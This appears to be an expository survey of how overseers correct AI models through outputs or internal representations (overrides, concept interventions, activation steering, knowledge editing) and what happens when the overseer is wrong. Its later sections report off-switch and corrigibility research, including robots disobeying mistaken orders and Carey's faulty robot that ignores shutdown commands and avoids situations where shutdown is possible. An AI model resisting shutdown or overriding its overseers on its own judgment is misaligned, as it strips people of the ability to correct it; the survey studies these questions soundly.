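# Correcting AI systems through their outputs or their internal representations when the overseer may be wrong

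## Two ways to correct a model, and how a correction can be wrong

An overseer who thinks an AI system has made a mistake can correct the system in two ways. Output-level correction changes or judges the system's answers. Representation-level correction changes the internal state or stored knowledge that produces those answers. The overseer is usually a person but can also be a rule or another model. Most researchers who study either kind of correction assume that the overseer is right, so much less is known about how each kind turns out when the overseer is wrong.

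*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that grades the severity of osteoarthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. The model first predicts ten clinical findings, including bone spurs, and then uses them to predict the grade. Suppose it reports a bone spur and severe arthritis, but the radiologist using it thinks the spur is an artifact of the image. She can replace the grade with her own, change "bone spur present" to "absent" and let the model work out a new grade, or have the model itself altered so that it stops making this mistake with other patients. If the spur was real, any of these corrections would be based on her mistake.

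### What there is to correct

The model calculates with two kinds of numbers. *Weights* are set during training and stay the same for every X-ray. *Activations* are the intermediate results for a particular X-ray. Most activations have no obvious meaning, but in a concept bottleneck model, the design that Koh and colleagues studied, training pushes one layer of them to match findings that radiologists already name. These named activations are the *concepts*, and the part of the model that turns them into an answer is the *readout*.

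In symbols, the answer is f(g(x)), where x is the X-ray, g computes the concepts and f is the readout. In an invented example, the readout computes 1.2 × (bone spur) + 0.9 × (joint narrowing) and reports severe arthritis when the total is above 1.5. With a spur value of 1 and a narrowing value of 0.6, the total is 1.74, so the answer is "severe". The distance to the threshold, 0.24, is the *margin*. If the radiologist sets the spur to 0, the total drops to 0.54 and the diagnosis changes. The size of that drop depends on the readout's weight of 1.2 as well as on the value she chose.

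### Correcting the output

The simplest output-level correction is the *override*, in which the overseer replaces the model's answer without changing the model. If the radiologist is wrong, her incorrect grade replaces the model's correct one in the record.

An *objection in text* needs a model that reads text, such as a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in words. The radiologist types that she sees no spur, and the model produces a new answer from the X-ray, its first answer and her message. It may change its answer or keep it, so an overseer's error affects the final answer only if the model changes its answer to agree with her.

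The other two methods work through training. For a *preference label*, the overseer compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to predict such preferences and then train the main model to score well on it. *Training on corrected answers* is more direct. The overseer supplies the answer the model should have given, and further training (fine-tuning) adjusts the weights until the model gives it. In both methods, the overseer works only with answers, and the training procedure determines what changes inside the model. Ostermann and colleagues note that feedback training often changes behavior globally instead of in one targeted place.

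### Correcting the representation

A *concept intervention* overwrites one predicted concept with the value the overseer believes is true. If g(x) gives the list of concepts ĉ, the radiologist replaces the entry ĉⱼ with her own cⱼ′ and leaves the other entries alone. The readout f then computes a new answer from the altered list. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, treats retouching the X-ray as a separate kind of intervention.

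*Activation steering* is for models whose activations carry no ready-made labels, mostly language models. While the model runs, the overseer adds a direction v to the activations h at some layer:

h becomes h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) finds v by running the model on prompts that show the wanted concept and prompts that do not, averaging the activations in each group, and subtracting one average from the other. For the knee model, the two groups would be X-rays with spurs and X-rays without. Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

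*Knowledge editing* changes a few weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. (The formula for the weight change itself depends on the method.) An edit has the form

(subject, relation, old object → new object)

which is the notation of *SCAN* (2026), an editing method, with the arrow added. An example in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) makes Claudia Sheinbaum the answer to "Who is the president of Mexico?" The standard tests then ask whether the model gives the new answer (reliability), whether it also does so when someone rewords the question (generality), and whether unrelated answers stay as they were (locality). None of the three checks that the new object is true. An edit that installed the wrong president could pass them all.

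*MedMKEB* (2025), another benchmark, covers medical images and represents each edit as an image, a question, the old answer and the new one. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) describes how a clinician would submit the image, the question and the answer she wants, and an editing algorithm would then update the model. This resembles training on a corrected answer, and LoRA, one of the four editors tested, is a common fine-tuning tool, so the line between correcting outputs and correcting representations is unclear here. Knowledge editing belongs on the representation side because it aims to change one stored fact and leave everything else in place.

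One can also edit a fact without changing the weights. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) adds a learned vector to the model's activations for a single word, such as a person's name, and the model then continues the text as if the new fact were true.

### One-off and standing corrections

An override and an ordinary concept intervention are both *one-off* corrections, which affect only one patient. When the radiologist clears the spur concept, the grade changes for that X-ray, but the correction doesn't carry over to the next. A *standing* correction stays in force for later inputs. Both channels allow both kinds of correction.

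| Correction | Channel | What the overseer supplies | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Output | A new answer | One case |
| Objection in text | Output | A message to the model | While the message stays in the conversation |
| Preference label | Output | A choice between two answers | Standing, once training has used it |
| Training on corrected answers | Output | Inputs with the right answers | Standing |
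| Concept intervention | Representation | A new value for one concept | One case, unless someone stores it |
| Activation steering | Representation | A direction and a strength | As long as it is switched on |
| Knowledge editing | Representation | A new object for one fact | Standing |

Researchers want concept interventions that last, so that an overseer doesn't have to correct the same mistake repeatedly. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory to the model that stores each intervention along with an encoding of the input that prompted it. When a new input is close enough to a stored mistake, the system automatically reapplies the intervention. On altered versions of a standard set of bird photographs, this raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1%. On just the images that the system matched to a stored mistake, accuracy rose from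 5.0% to 88.7%.

Steinmann and colleagues got these impressive numbers by simulating the human interventions with true labels, on what they call the common assumption that people provide correct values. They did not test wrong interventions. The memory compares inputs and has no independent way to tell a good intervention from a bad one, so if a radiologist wrongly clears a spur on one knee, the memory could reapply that mistake to every similar knee.

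A more drastic option is to change the readout. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) contrasts intervening, which changes the result for a single sample, with a *global edit*, which changes the model's behavior everywhere. Removing a concept's weight from the readout is a global edit. In the toy readout, setting the 1.2 weight to zero would make the grade ignore bone spurs in every patient.

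In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) use training to make one-off interventions last. For each chest X-ray or ultrasound image that their model misdiagnosed, an algorithm tries different concept values until the model gives the correct diagnosis. The researchers then fine-tune the readout on the altered concepts. Accuracy on the chest X-rays rose from 57% to 59%. Because the algorithm searches for the correct diagnosis, it can settle on concept values that are false for the image. Domain experts reviewed interventions on the ultrasound data, but the method can train a readout on false concept values even when every diagnosis in the training set is correct.

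### Five ways for the overseer to be wrong

The simplest error is *wrong content*, where the overseer enters a false value, as when the radiologist marks a bone spur as absent although it is there. Koh and colleagues did not test this. They used an oracle, a program that looks up the recorded value of a concept, and correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They describe the results of their parallel experiment on birds as optimistic because they assume that experts make no mistakes. In the knee data, two radiologists read each severity grade, with a third to settle certain disagreements, but only one reader recorded the bone spurs, so the oracle's "true" values for spurs were one person's opinion. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a study of cancer imaging, still corrects concepts with true labels, and lists as a limitation that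 this presupposes knowing which predictions are wrong.

Hernandez and colleagues deliberately inserted false facts to see how far their edits could control GPT-J, a language model from 2021. When they edited in the "fact" that the Kingdom of the Netherlands is located in Antarctica, the model described it as a country in Antarctica and added that it was the third-largest in the world. Stating the falsehood in the prompt worked about as well. But when they stated in the prompt that Leonhard Euler's field was opera, the model still described a mathematician, whereas after the internal edit it described a composer born in Venice. These are only a couple of printed examples from a small, old model, so they are weak evidence. They show how a false statement might fail to change a model's output when it is in the prompt, yet change it when the same falsehood is inserted into the model's internal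 representations.

*Wrong place* means that what the overseer changes is not what its label says. The radiologist may be right that there is no spur and still do harm if the activation labelled "bone spur" really tracks something else, say the type of scanner. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) gives an example from a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. It examines a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it is most active in passages where the model disclaims being a person. Asked about its identity, the unsteered model produced such disclaimers 87.5% of the time. Turning the feature up to the top of the range reduced that rate to zero, although the label would lead an overseer to expect an increase. Halfway up the range, the model had shifted into the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those samples were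 fully coherent.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation for some of these failures. Some features mainly detect a pattern in the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. One feature that responds to the word "primary" had no steering effect at low or medium strength, and at high strength the model only repeated "school". Selecting features by their effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold.

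*Wrong strength* is mostly a problem for steering. Too small an α has no effect, and too large an α makes the text incoherent. In an example from Arad and colleagues, steering with a "hair" feature produces a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair at one strength and "hair hair hair" at a higher one. Stronger steering also doesn't reliably produce more of the trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that expression of the steered trait peaks at low to moderate strengths and then declines, while coherence drops throughout.

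A good setting also doesn't carry over from one model to another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the same α can be negligible at one layer or in one model and overwhelming in another, because activations differ so much in size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average sizes of about 1,577 in Qwen and 35 in a Llama model, so a push of 10 is more than a quarter of the typical activation in Llama and well under 1% in Qwen. Concept interventions largely avoid this problem because setting a concept to "absent" doesn't require choosing a strength. But where the readout takes raw scores instead of yes-or-no values, someone still has to decide how low a score counts as "absent".

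*Wrong scope* means that a correction is right for the case the overseer had in mind but wrong for others it also applies to. Zhu and colleagues describe an edit that corrected a model's answer about consolidation, a filling of the air spaces in the lung, on a patient's first scan. The patient's scan three months later was healthy, but the edited model reported consolidation there too, although it had answered correctly before the edit. Zhu and colleagues also tested models on other questions about the same images. After a series of LoRA edits, only 3% to 11% of the answers that had been correct remained so, depending on the model. Each edit was meant to install a correct answer, so these losses were side effects of right corrections. Steering can also have the wrong scope. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of a steering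 direction varies between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of the intended one.

*Incomplete correction* leaves the system half changed. The model of Koh and colleagues has four graded bone-spur concepts, for the inner and outer sides of the femur and the tibia. If a radiologist corrects one and overlooks the others, the readout receives a description of the knee that she herself thinks is wrong. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives a factual example about the musician Prince. If an edit changes who his sibling is, the model's answer about the sibling's profession has to change too, and so does its answer to "Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records?", since Prince founded it. An edit can change the answer to the question it targets but leave these related answers unchanged, so that the model gives incompatible answers depending on how a user asks.

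### Measuring graceful degradation

A wrong correction can do harm whether it is made through a model's outputs or its internal representations. A more realistic goal than making errors harmless is *graceful degradation*, which means that as the overseer makes more errors, performance falls slowly and visibly, and someone can restore it. There are four measures of graceful degradation.

The *slope* is the performance lost per unit of overseer error. If P(e) is performance when a share e of the corrections is wrong, the average slope from 0 to e is (P(0) − P(e)) / e. Suppose accuracy is 90% with a perfect overseer and 84% when one correction in ten is wrong. The average slope is then 0.6 points of accuracy per percentage point of error. Whether that loss is tolerable depends on the model's accuracy without corrections. If that is 87%, and the decline is linear, the corrections stop improving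 accuracy when 5% of them are wrong.

The *worst case* is the most damage that a wrong correction can do, which can't be seen in an average. A mistaken override spoils one grade, while a mistaken global edit to the readout could spoil the grade of every patient whose diagnosis depends on a bone spur. Zhu and colleagues address a similar problem by combining their ten scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is very low. On one medical model, LoRA succeeded on 96% of the requested corrections but scored only 0.21 overall.

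*Visibility* is how likely someone is to notice the error. Anyone who compares the radiologist's grade with the model's can see that they differ. A grade computed from a wrong concept looks like any other grade, unless the system also displays the concept and marks it as altered. A false stored fact shows up only when a question involves it. Automatic checks can also miss damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual detectors for broken text, which check for loops and abnormal length, flagged no degeneration in some steered outputs whose vocabulary variety had fallen to a third of normal.

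*Reversibility* is how easily someone can undo a correction once they have noticed that it is wrong. Ostermann and colleagues use the same criterion to compare ways of adapting a model, and add that undoing the change should leave no lasting side effects. In a qualitative comparison that they call indicative, they rate steering as easy to reverse and full fine-tuning as hard. Steering stops when the overseer stops adding the vector, and a stored concept intervention stops when someone deletes it from the memory. A hospital that kept a copy of the old weights can also roll back a bad knowledge edit, but it loses every good edit made since the copy was saved, unless it recorded those edits and can reapply them.

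## What theory predicts about wrong corrections

Basic probability predicts a good deal about what a wrong correction will do. The simplest case is the override, because the overseer's answer becomes the final answer.

### When an override helps

Suppose the radiologist overrides the model on some of its X-rays. On those cases her accuracy replaces the model's, so

change in accuracy = P(overseer right) − P(model right)

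where both probabilities refer only to the cases she overrides. Overriding therefore helps only where she is the better judge. That can be true even if she is the worse judge overall.

For example, take 1,000 X-rays with a yes-or-no diagnosis. The model is right on 950 and the overseer is right on 900, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 140 X-rays, and the model will be right on 95 of these. If she overrides every disagreement, accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, because every final answer is then hers. If she overrides the model only on the 20 X-rays where she can see an artifact, and is right on 15 of them, she corrects 15 errors and introduces 5, so accuracy rises to 96%.

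*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) states this rule formally for a system that sends each case to either a person or a model. The person should decide when her chance of being right on that input is at least as high as that of the best possible model guess. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, a 2023 paper about models that hand cases to other models, shows that the harm from choosing the wrong judge is proportional to the gap between the two judges' chances of being right.

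In practice, nobody knows these chances exactly, and they change. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Early in the morning they correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy patients, a share known as specificity, but by late morning they cleared only 71.70%. If a model's specificity stayed at 77% all day, it would do worse than these radiologists at first and better than them a few hours later.

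The overseer's confidence isn't a reliable guide either. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) assumes that both parties are *calibrated*, meaning that when one of them gives a probability of 80%, the event happens 80% of the time. It proves that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. Going with whoever is more confident can therefore do worse than either party alone, and so can averaging the two probabilities.

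This is because calibration describes all of the overseer's cases, whereas she overrides the model only when they disagree. Say she is 95% sure on each of 100 X-rays and is right on 95. If the model disagrees with her on six of them, including all five of her mistakes, only one of her six overrides is right. Peng and colleagues make an exception for complete certainty, because a calibrated overseer who is completely certain is never wrong. They suggest letting one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. Data on how the two parties perform together can also avoid the theorem's limit.

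None of this arithmetic applies directly to preference labels, because training pools many of them before any one affects an answer.

### When a wrong concept changes the answer

A concept intervention has to pass through the readout, which can absorb a mistake or amplify it. For a linear readout the calculation is short. The score is

s = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

and the answer depends on whether s is above a threshold. If the overseer replaces the predicted value ĉⱼ with cⱼ′, the score changes by wⱼ(cⱼ′ − ĉⱼ). The answer flips only if this change is towards the threshold and bigger than the margin.

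In the invented knee readout, the margin was 0.24, and clearing the spur (weight 1.2) was enough to change the diagnosis. Joint narrowing has a weight of 0.9, so wrongly lowering its value from 0.6 to 0.4 takes only 0.18 off the margin, and the diagnosis does not change. Wrongly lowering it to 0.3 takes off 0.27, and the diagnosis changes. A radiologist who sees only the concepts and the grade cannot tell which of her mistakes will change the diagnosis.

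If she makes several edits, their effects on the score add up. Two wrong edits can push in the same direction or partly cancel. (For the same reason, a correct edit can make the answer worse, if it removes one of two errors that were cancelling out.)

The effect of an edit also depends on what the model predicted before it. Suppose the spur is real and the model gives it a value of 0.9. Correctly setting it to 1 raises the score by 0.12, while wrongly setting it to 0 lowers the score by 1.08, nine times as much. If the model had given the spur a value of 0.1, the correct edit would have had the larger effect. Edits therefore change the score most when they contradict the model. This means the override condition also applies to individual concepts, and the overseer needs to be right more often than the model on the concepts where they disagree.

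Steering works similarly if the rest of the network is roughly linear. Adding αv to the activations changes a score w·h by α(w·v), so a wrong direction flips the answer once this change exceeds the margin. Doubling α doubles the change and flips more answers. Language models are far from linear, so this is at best an approximation for weak steering.

Some proofs also show that concept interventions help, but they assume the interventions are correct. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proves that interventions lower an upper bound on the model's error rate. In that proof, intervening on a concept means setting it to its true value, so the guarantee doesn't cover an overseer who enters a false value.

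### Three concepts and a 10% error rate

Suppose a readout uses three yes-or-no concepts and the overseer sets all of them. She gets each one wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. If she overrode the answer directly with the same error rate, she would be wrong 10% of the time.

A majority readout answers "yes" if at least two of the three concepts are present. When all three are present, the answer is wrong only if there are at least two mistakes, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

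When only two concepts are really present, there is less room for error. The answer is still right if she sets both correctly (0.9² = 0.81), or if she misses one but wrongly marks the absent concept as present (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.018). The chance of a wrong answer is therefore 17.2%.

A readout might instead answer "yes" only if all three concepts are present. When they are, a single mistake makes the answer wrong, and the probability of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. The errors are mostly false "no" answers. If all three concepts are absent, she would have to get every one wrong to produce a false "yes", which happens once in a thousand cases. If the concepts were the required criteria for a diagnosis, she would seldom diagnose a patient who met none of them, but she would miss more than a quarter of the true cases.

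Redundancy reduces the overseer's errors, while thin margins and conjunctions (readouts that need every concept) amplify them. The difference grows with the number of concepts. When five concepts are all present, the majority readout is wrong 0.9% of the time and the all-required readout is wrong 41% of the time.

The 2.8% is a best case, though. If all eight combinations of the three concepts are equally likely, the majority readout is wrong 13.6% of the time on average, which is worse than overriding the answer. This follows from a general result about *noise stability*, which is how often a function keeps its value when some of its inputs are randomly changed. A function is *balanced* if it gives "yes" and "no" equally often. *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) explains that the most stable balanced functions are "dictatorships", which copy one input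 and ignore the rest. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the intuition that noise has more ways to change a function's value when the function has more inputs. A readout that copies one concept is wrong 10% of the time. So if the concepts are independent and evenly split, no balanced readout can beat a direct override with the same error rate.

Real concepts are rarely independent. Bone spurs on different parts of the same knee probably tend to occur together, which helps the majority readout. In this example, the majority readout beats the override when the three concepts are all present or all absent in more than half of the cases.

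Independent *mistakes* are a separate assumption, which is doubtful when one person judges all three concepts from the same blurry image. Peng and colleagues point out that Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for majority votes, also requires independent votes. If the overseer always gets all three concepts right or all three wrong, then both readouts are wrong 10% of the time when all three concepts are present. The majority readout loses its advantage, and the all-required readout is no longer worse than an override.

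The example also assumes that she judges concepts and answers equally well. She might be better at concepts, since "is there a spur?" is a narrower question than "how severe is the arthritis?". She might be worse if she is used to judging the knee as a whole. The table gives the error rate on each concept at which editing concepts would do as badly as an override that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Readout | True concepts | Wrong answers if 10% of concept values are wrong | Concept error rate that gives 10% wrong answers |
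|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1, 1, 1 | 2.8% | 19.6% |
| Majority | 1, 1, 0 | 17.2% | 5.4% |
| All three required | 1, 1, 1 | 27.1% | 3.5% |

With a majority readout and three present concepts, the overseer's error rate on concepts could be almost twice her error rate on answers and she would still break even. With the all-required readout, it would have to be about a third of her error rate on answers. Which situation is more common is an empirical question. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports pronounced losses from even slight intervention errors in one set of simulations, as one would expect if thin margins were common.

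### How errors add up over time

So far each mistake has affected one patient. Now suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a model gives 10,000 answers a day and a wrong standing edit spoils 2% of them. If nobody notices for five days, the edit causes

10,000 × 0.02 × 5 = 1,000 errors.

A wrong one-off override causes one error. To cause 1,000 errors this way, the overseer would have to make 1,000 separate wrong overrides, which would give her many more chances to notice that something was wrong.

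Testing an edit before it goes live helps, but a random sample can miss the answers it spoils. If the hospital tries this edit on 100 randomly chosen cases, there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of the answers will be spoiled. For an edit that spoils one answer in a thousand, the chance is 90%. Testing the cases that the edit is most likely to affect would be better, if anyone can identify them.

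Standing edits also multiply the benefits of correct corrections. Suppose that a correct edit fixes 50 answers a day, a wrong one spoils 200, and both last equally long. Standing edits then do more harm than good once more than one in five is wrong. If a correct edit fixed as many answers as a wrong one spoiled, standing edits would do more good than harm as long as most of them were correct.

This calculation depends on how long a correction lasts and how many inputs it affects, whether the correction is made through outputs or internal representations. It therefore applies to fine-tuning on wrong answers as much as to knowledge editing.

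### Should a machine obey a fallible human?

A model can reject an overseer's written objection, but not an override or a concept intervention. A model that could tell good instructions from bad ones would protect against a mistaken overseer, but it could also wrongly ignore a good instruction.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this trade-off in a simple model. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do one of three things:

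- act immediately, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, after which she either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0)

The robot's goal is to maximize value for her, so the two have no conflict of interest. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

which is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative.

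If she is perfectly rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good, because her decision gives the robot information it lacks.

It no longer holds if she makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

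Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and a correction is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. So a robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and when her decisions track the action's real value, and less reason when it has a strong view and she often overrules it. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

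*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to any belief and any pattern of human error. In this version, the robot should wait instead of acting if the harm the human's correct vetoes prevent is greater than the value her wrong vetoes destroy.

As an invented example, suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one is worth −20, and the robot thinks the action is 70% likely to be good. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 5.7. Waiting is better as long as the person's error rate is below about 46%. But if the robot is 98% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if the error rate is below about 4%. This is the override condition with each mistake weighted by the value it loses.

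Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Designers could make the robot so uncertain that it always defers, but the extra uncertainty would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot a series of orders. She knows what she values, but her orders are sometimes mistaken. The robot estimates her preferences from these orders and does what seems best by that estimate, even if that differs from her latest order. Milli and colleagues compare this robot with one that always obeys.

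"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always follows orders. The best robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can gain in the long run by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence of what she wants. Eventually it follows only the orders that are best for her. In this model, an overseer's mistakes are a reason for the robot to check her orders.

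A concept bottleneck model does no such checking. When the radiologist marks the spur as absent, the readout uses her value as if it were true, even if the X-ray clearly shows a spur. This is blind obedience about the concept, and the only protection against a wrong edit is the readout's margin. A model could instead weigh her value against its own evidence, but it would then sometimes reject her correct edits.

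### When the machine misjudges the overseer

These results depend on the robot having an accurate model of the person. Milli and colleagues simulated robots with inaccurate models, using actions with ten features that the person cares about to different degrees. If the robot's model leaves out some of these features, it obeys less than it should and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. If the model includes irrelevant features instead, the robot obeys more than it needs to but still does better than one that always obeys.

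A robot that picks the preferences under which the person's orders are most likely (the maximum-likelihood estimate) takes the same actions whatever error rate it assumes for her, but the theoretically optimal robot's actions can depend on that assumption. Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys the first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether its model can explain each one. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

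Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that this doesn't go far enough. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. Carey's example is a robot with a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function. In half of those cases, the error leads to an action that makes the person lose 50. This happens 5% of the time, which lowers her average result by 2.5. She can gain at most 2 in any round, so her average result is negative whatever she does.

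Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot is certain that it has the right reward function, so the human's instruction to stop gives it no reason to obey. If programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, she can get an average of 0.9. But this works only if the robot can't avoid situations where the command is available, and in another version of the game it takes a different route to avoid them. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve the problem either, because a large enough reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly.

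Carey also shows how a faulty robot could pass the trial period. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat two different actions as the same one. The person always chooses the better one, so the robot's predictions look perfect and it passes the trial. It then always performs the worse one. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown commands. Carey proposes a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify and works even when the rest of the system has many errors.

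This seems a strong objection to relying on a machine's judgment as the only safeguard. It doesn't refute the theorems, which assume a correct model. But people most need an off switch when the machine is faulty, and a wrong model of the overseer is one such fault.

There is a further difficulty even if the machine's model is correct and the person is perfectly rational, because she may lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI assistant has to delete some files. The person knows whether her operating system is the old or the new version, and the assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

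| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. The person can keep the same policy, which is always right for new code. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less.

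Missing information can also stop an overseer from making a correction she should make. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a failing shelf bracket. Its planned grasp would probably topple the stack, with an average loss of 840. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. If there is none, the grasp is worth 430, so her estimate is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and she would let the robot go ahead. Asking her carries a penalty and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls. The problem disappears if the two agree beforehand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because she then takes the question as a warning and stops the grasp.

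Other researchers try to guarantee obedience without relying on the machine's estimate of the person. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of utility functions is enough to make an agent *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, in a one-round adaptation of Garber and colleagues' game. Such a guarantee would prevent the machine from ignoring a correct instruction, but it would also make it follow a wrong one. In these models, a mistaken shutdown does limited damage because it loses only the value of the action it prevented. But a radiologist who wrongly edits a concept gets a different diagnosis instead of no diagnosis, and acting on it could be worse for the patient than having none.

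## Simulated wrong edits in concept bottleneck models

The harm from a wrong concept value depends on the readout's margins, and simulation is the easiest way to find out how small those margins are in practice. A researcher takes a dataset with recorded concepts for every image and enters the opposite values for some of them. Few papers do this. All the edits described here were simulated.

Most of these experiments use CUB, a set of almost 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. Researchers usually keep 112 of its yes-or-no concepts, such as "has white wings", and the model has to name the species.

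### How training shapes the response to an edit

*Independent* training teaches the two parts of the model separately. The concept predictor learns to get from images to true concepts, the readout learns to get from true concepts to answers, and the researchers join them afterwards. In *sequential* training the concept predictor comes first, and the readout then learns from its predictions, mistakes included. *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimize

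error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concept errors count.

An independently trained readout learns only from true concept values, so an edited concept resembles its training data. A sequentially trained readout has adapted to the concept predictor's typical mistakes, so true values can differ from the inputs it was trained on. Joint training allows *leakage*, in which concept values carry extra information about the answer, and an edit overwrites that information.

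When Koh and colleagues introduced concept interventions in 2020, they tested correct edits with all three kinds of training. The edits reduced error on knee X-rays, and models with independent or sequential training sometimes overtook jointly trained ones once the corrections began. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison on the birds. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 60% to 99% after independent training, from 75% to 96% after joint training, and from 53% to 83% after sequential training. The independently trained model gained the most, presumably because its answer depends so heavily on the concept values. This dependence is also a reason to expect large losses when the values are wrong.

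### Two vectors for each concept

A standard concept bottleneck model has one number for each concept, which leaves no room for anything the concept list omits. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, use a vector for each concept instead, with 16 numbers in the bird experiments. From each image, their model computes a "present" vector c⁺ and an "absent" vector c⁻ for every concept. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and the readout receives the mixture

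c = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

If p is 0.9 for "has black wings", the mixture is mostly the "present" vector. An overseer who marks the concept as absent sets p to 0, and the readout then receives only the "absent" vector, c⁻.

But c⁻ also comes from the image, so it can contain information about the bird that has nothing to do with black wings. Suppose each vector has two numbers, c⁺ is (1, 0.8) and c⁻ is (0, 0.8), and the second number reflects some other feature of the bird. Wrongly marking the concept as absent changes the first number from 0.9 to 0 and leaves the second at 0.8. If the readout uses both numbers, some evidence for the right species remains after the mistake. In a standard model, the readout receives only the overseer's 0 for this concept.

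During training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also replace p with the true value for a random quarter of the concepts. This trains the readout on edited inputs, but the edits are always correct.

They set randomly chosen concepts to wrong values for the bird photographs and for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and plotted accuracy against the number of errors. The standard models lost accuracy quickly. The concept embedding model lost little accuracy after a few errors, but more as errors accumulated. A third design, the hybrid model, adds unlabeled numbers to the concept layer. It hardly reacted to either wrong or correct edits, so its tolerance of errors is of little use to an overseer.

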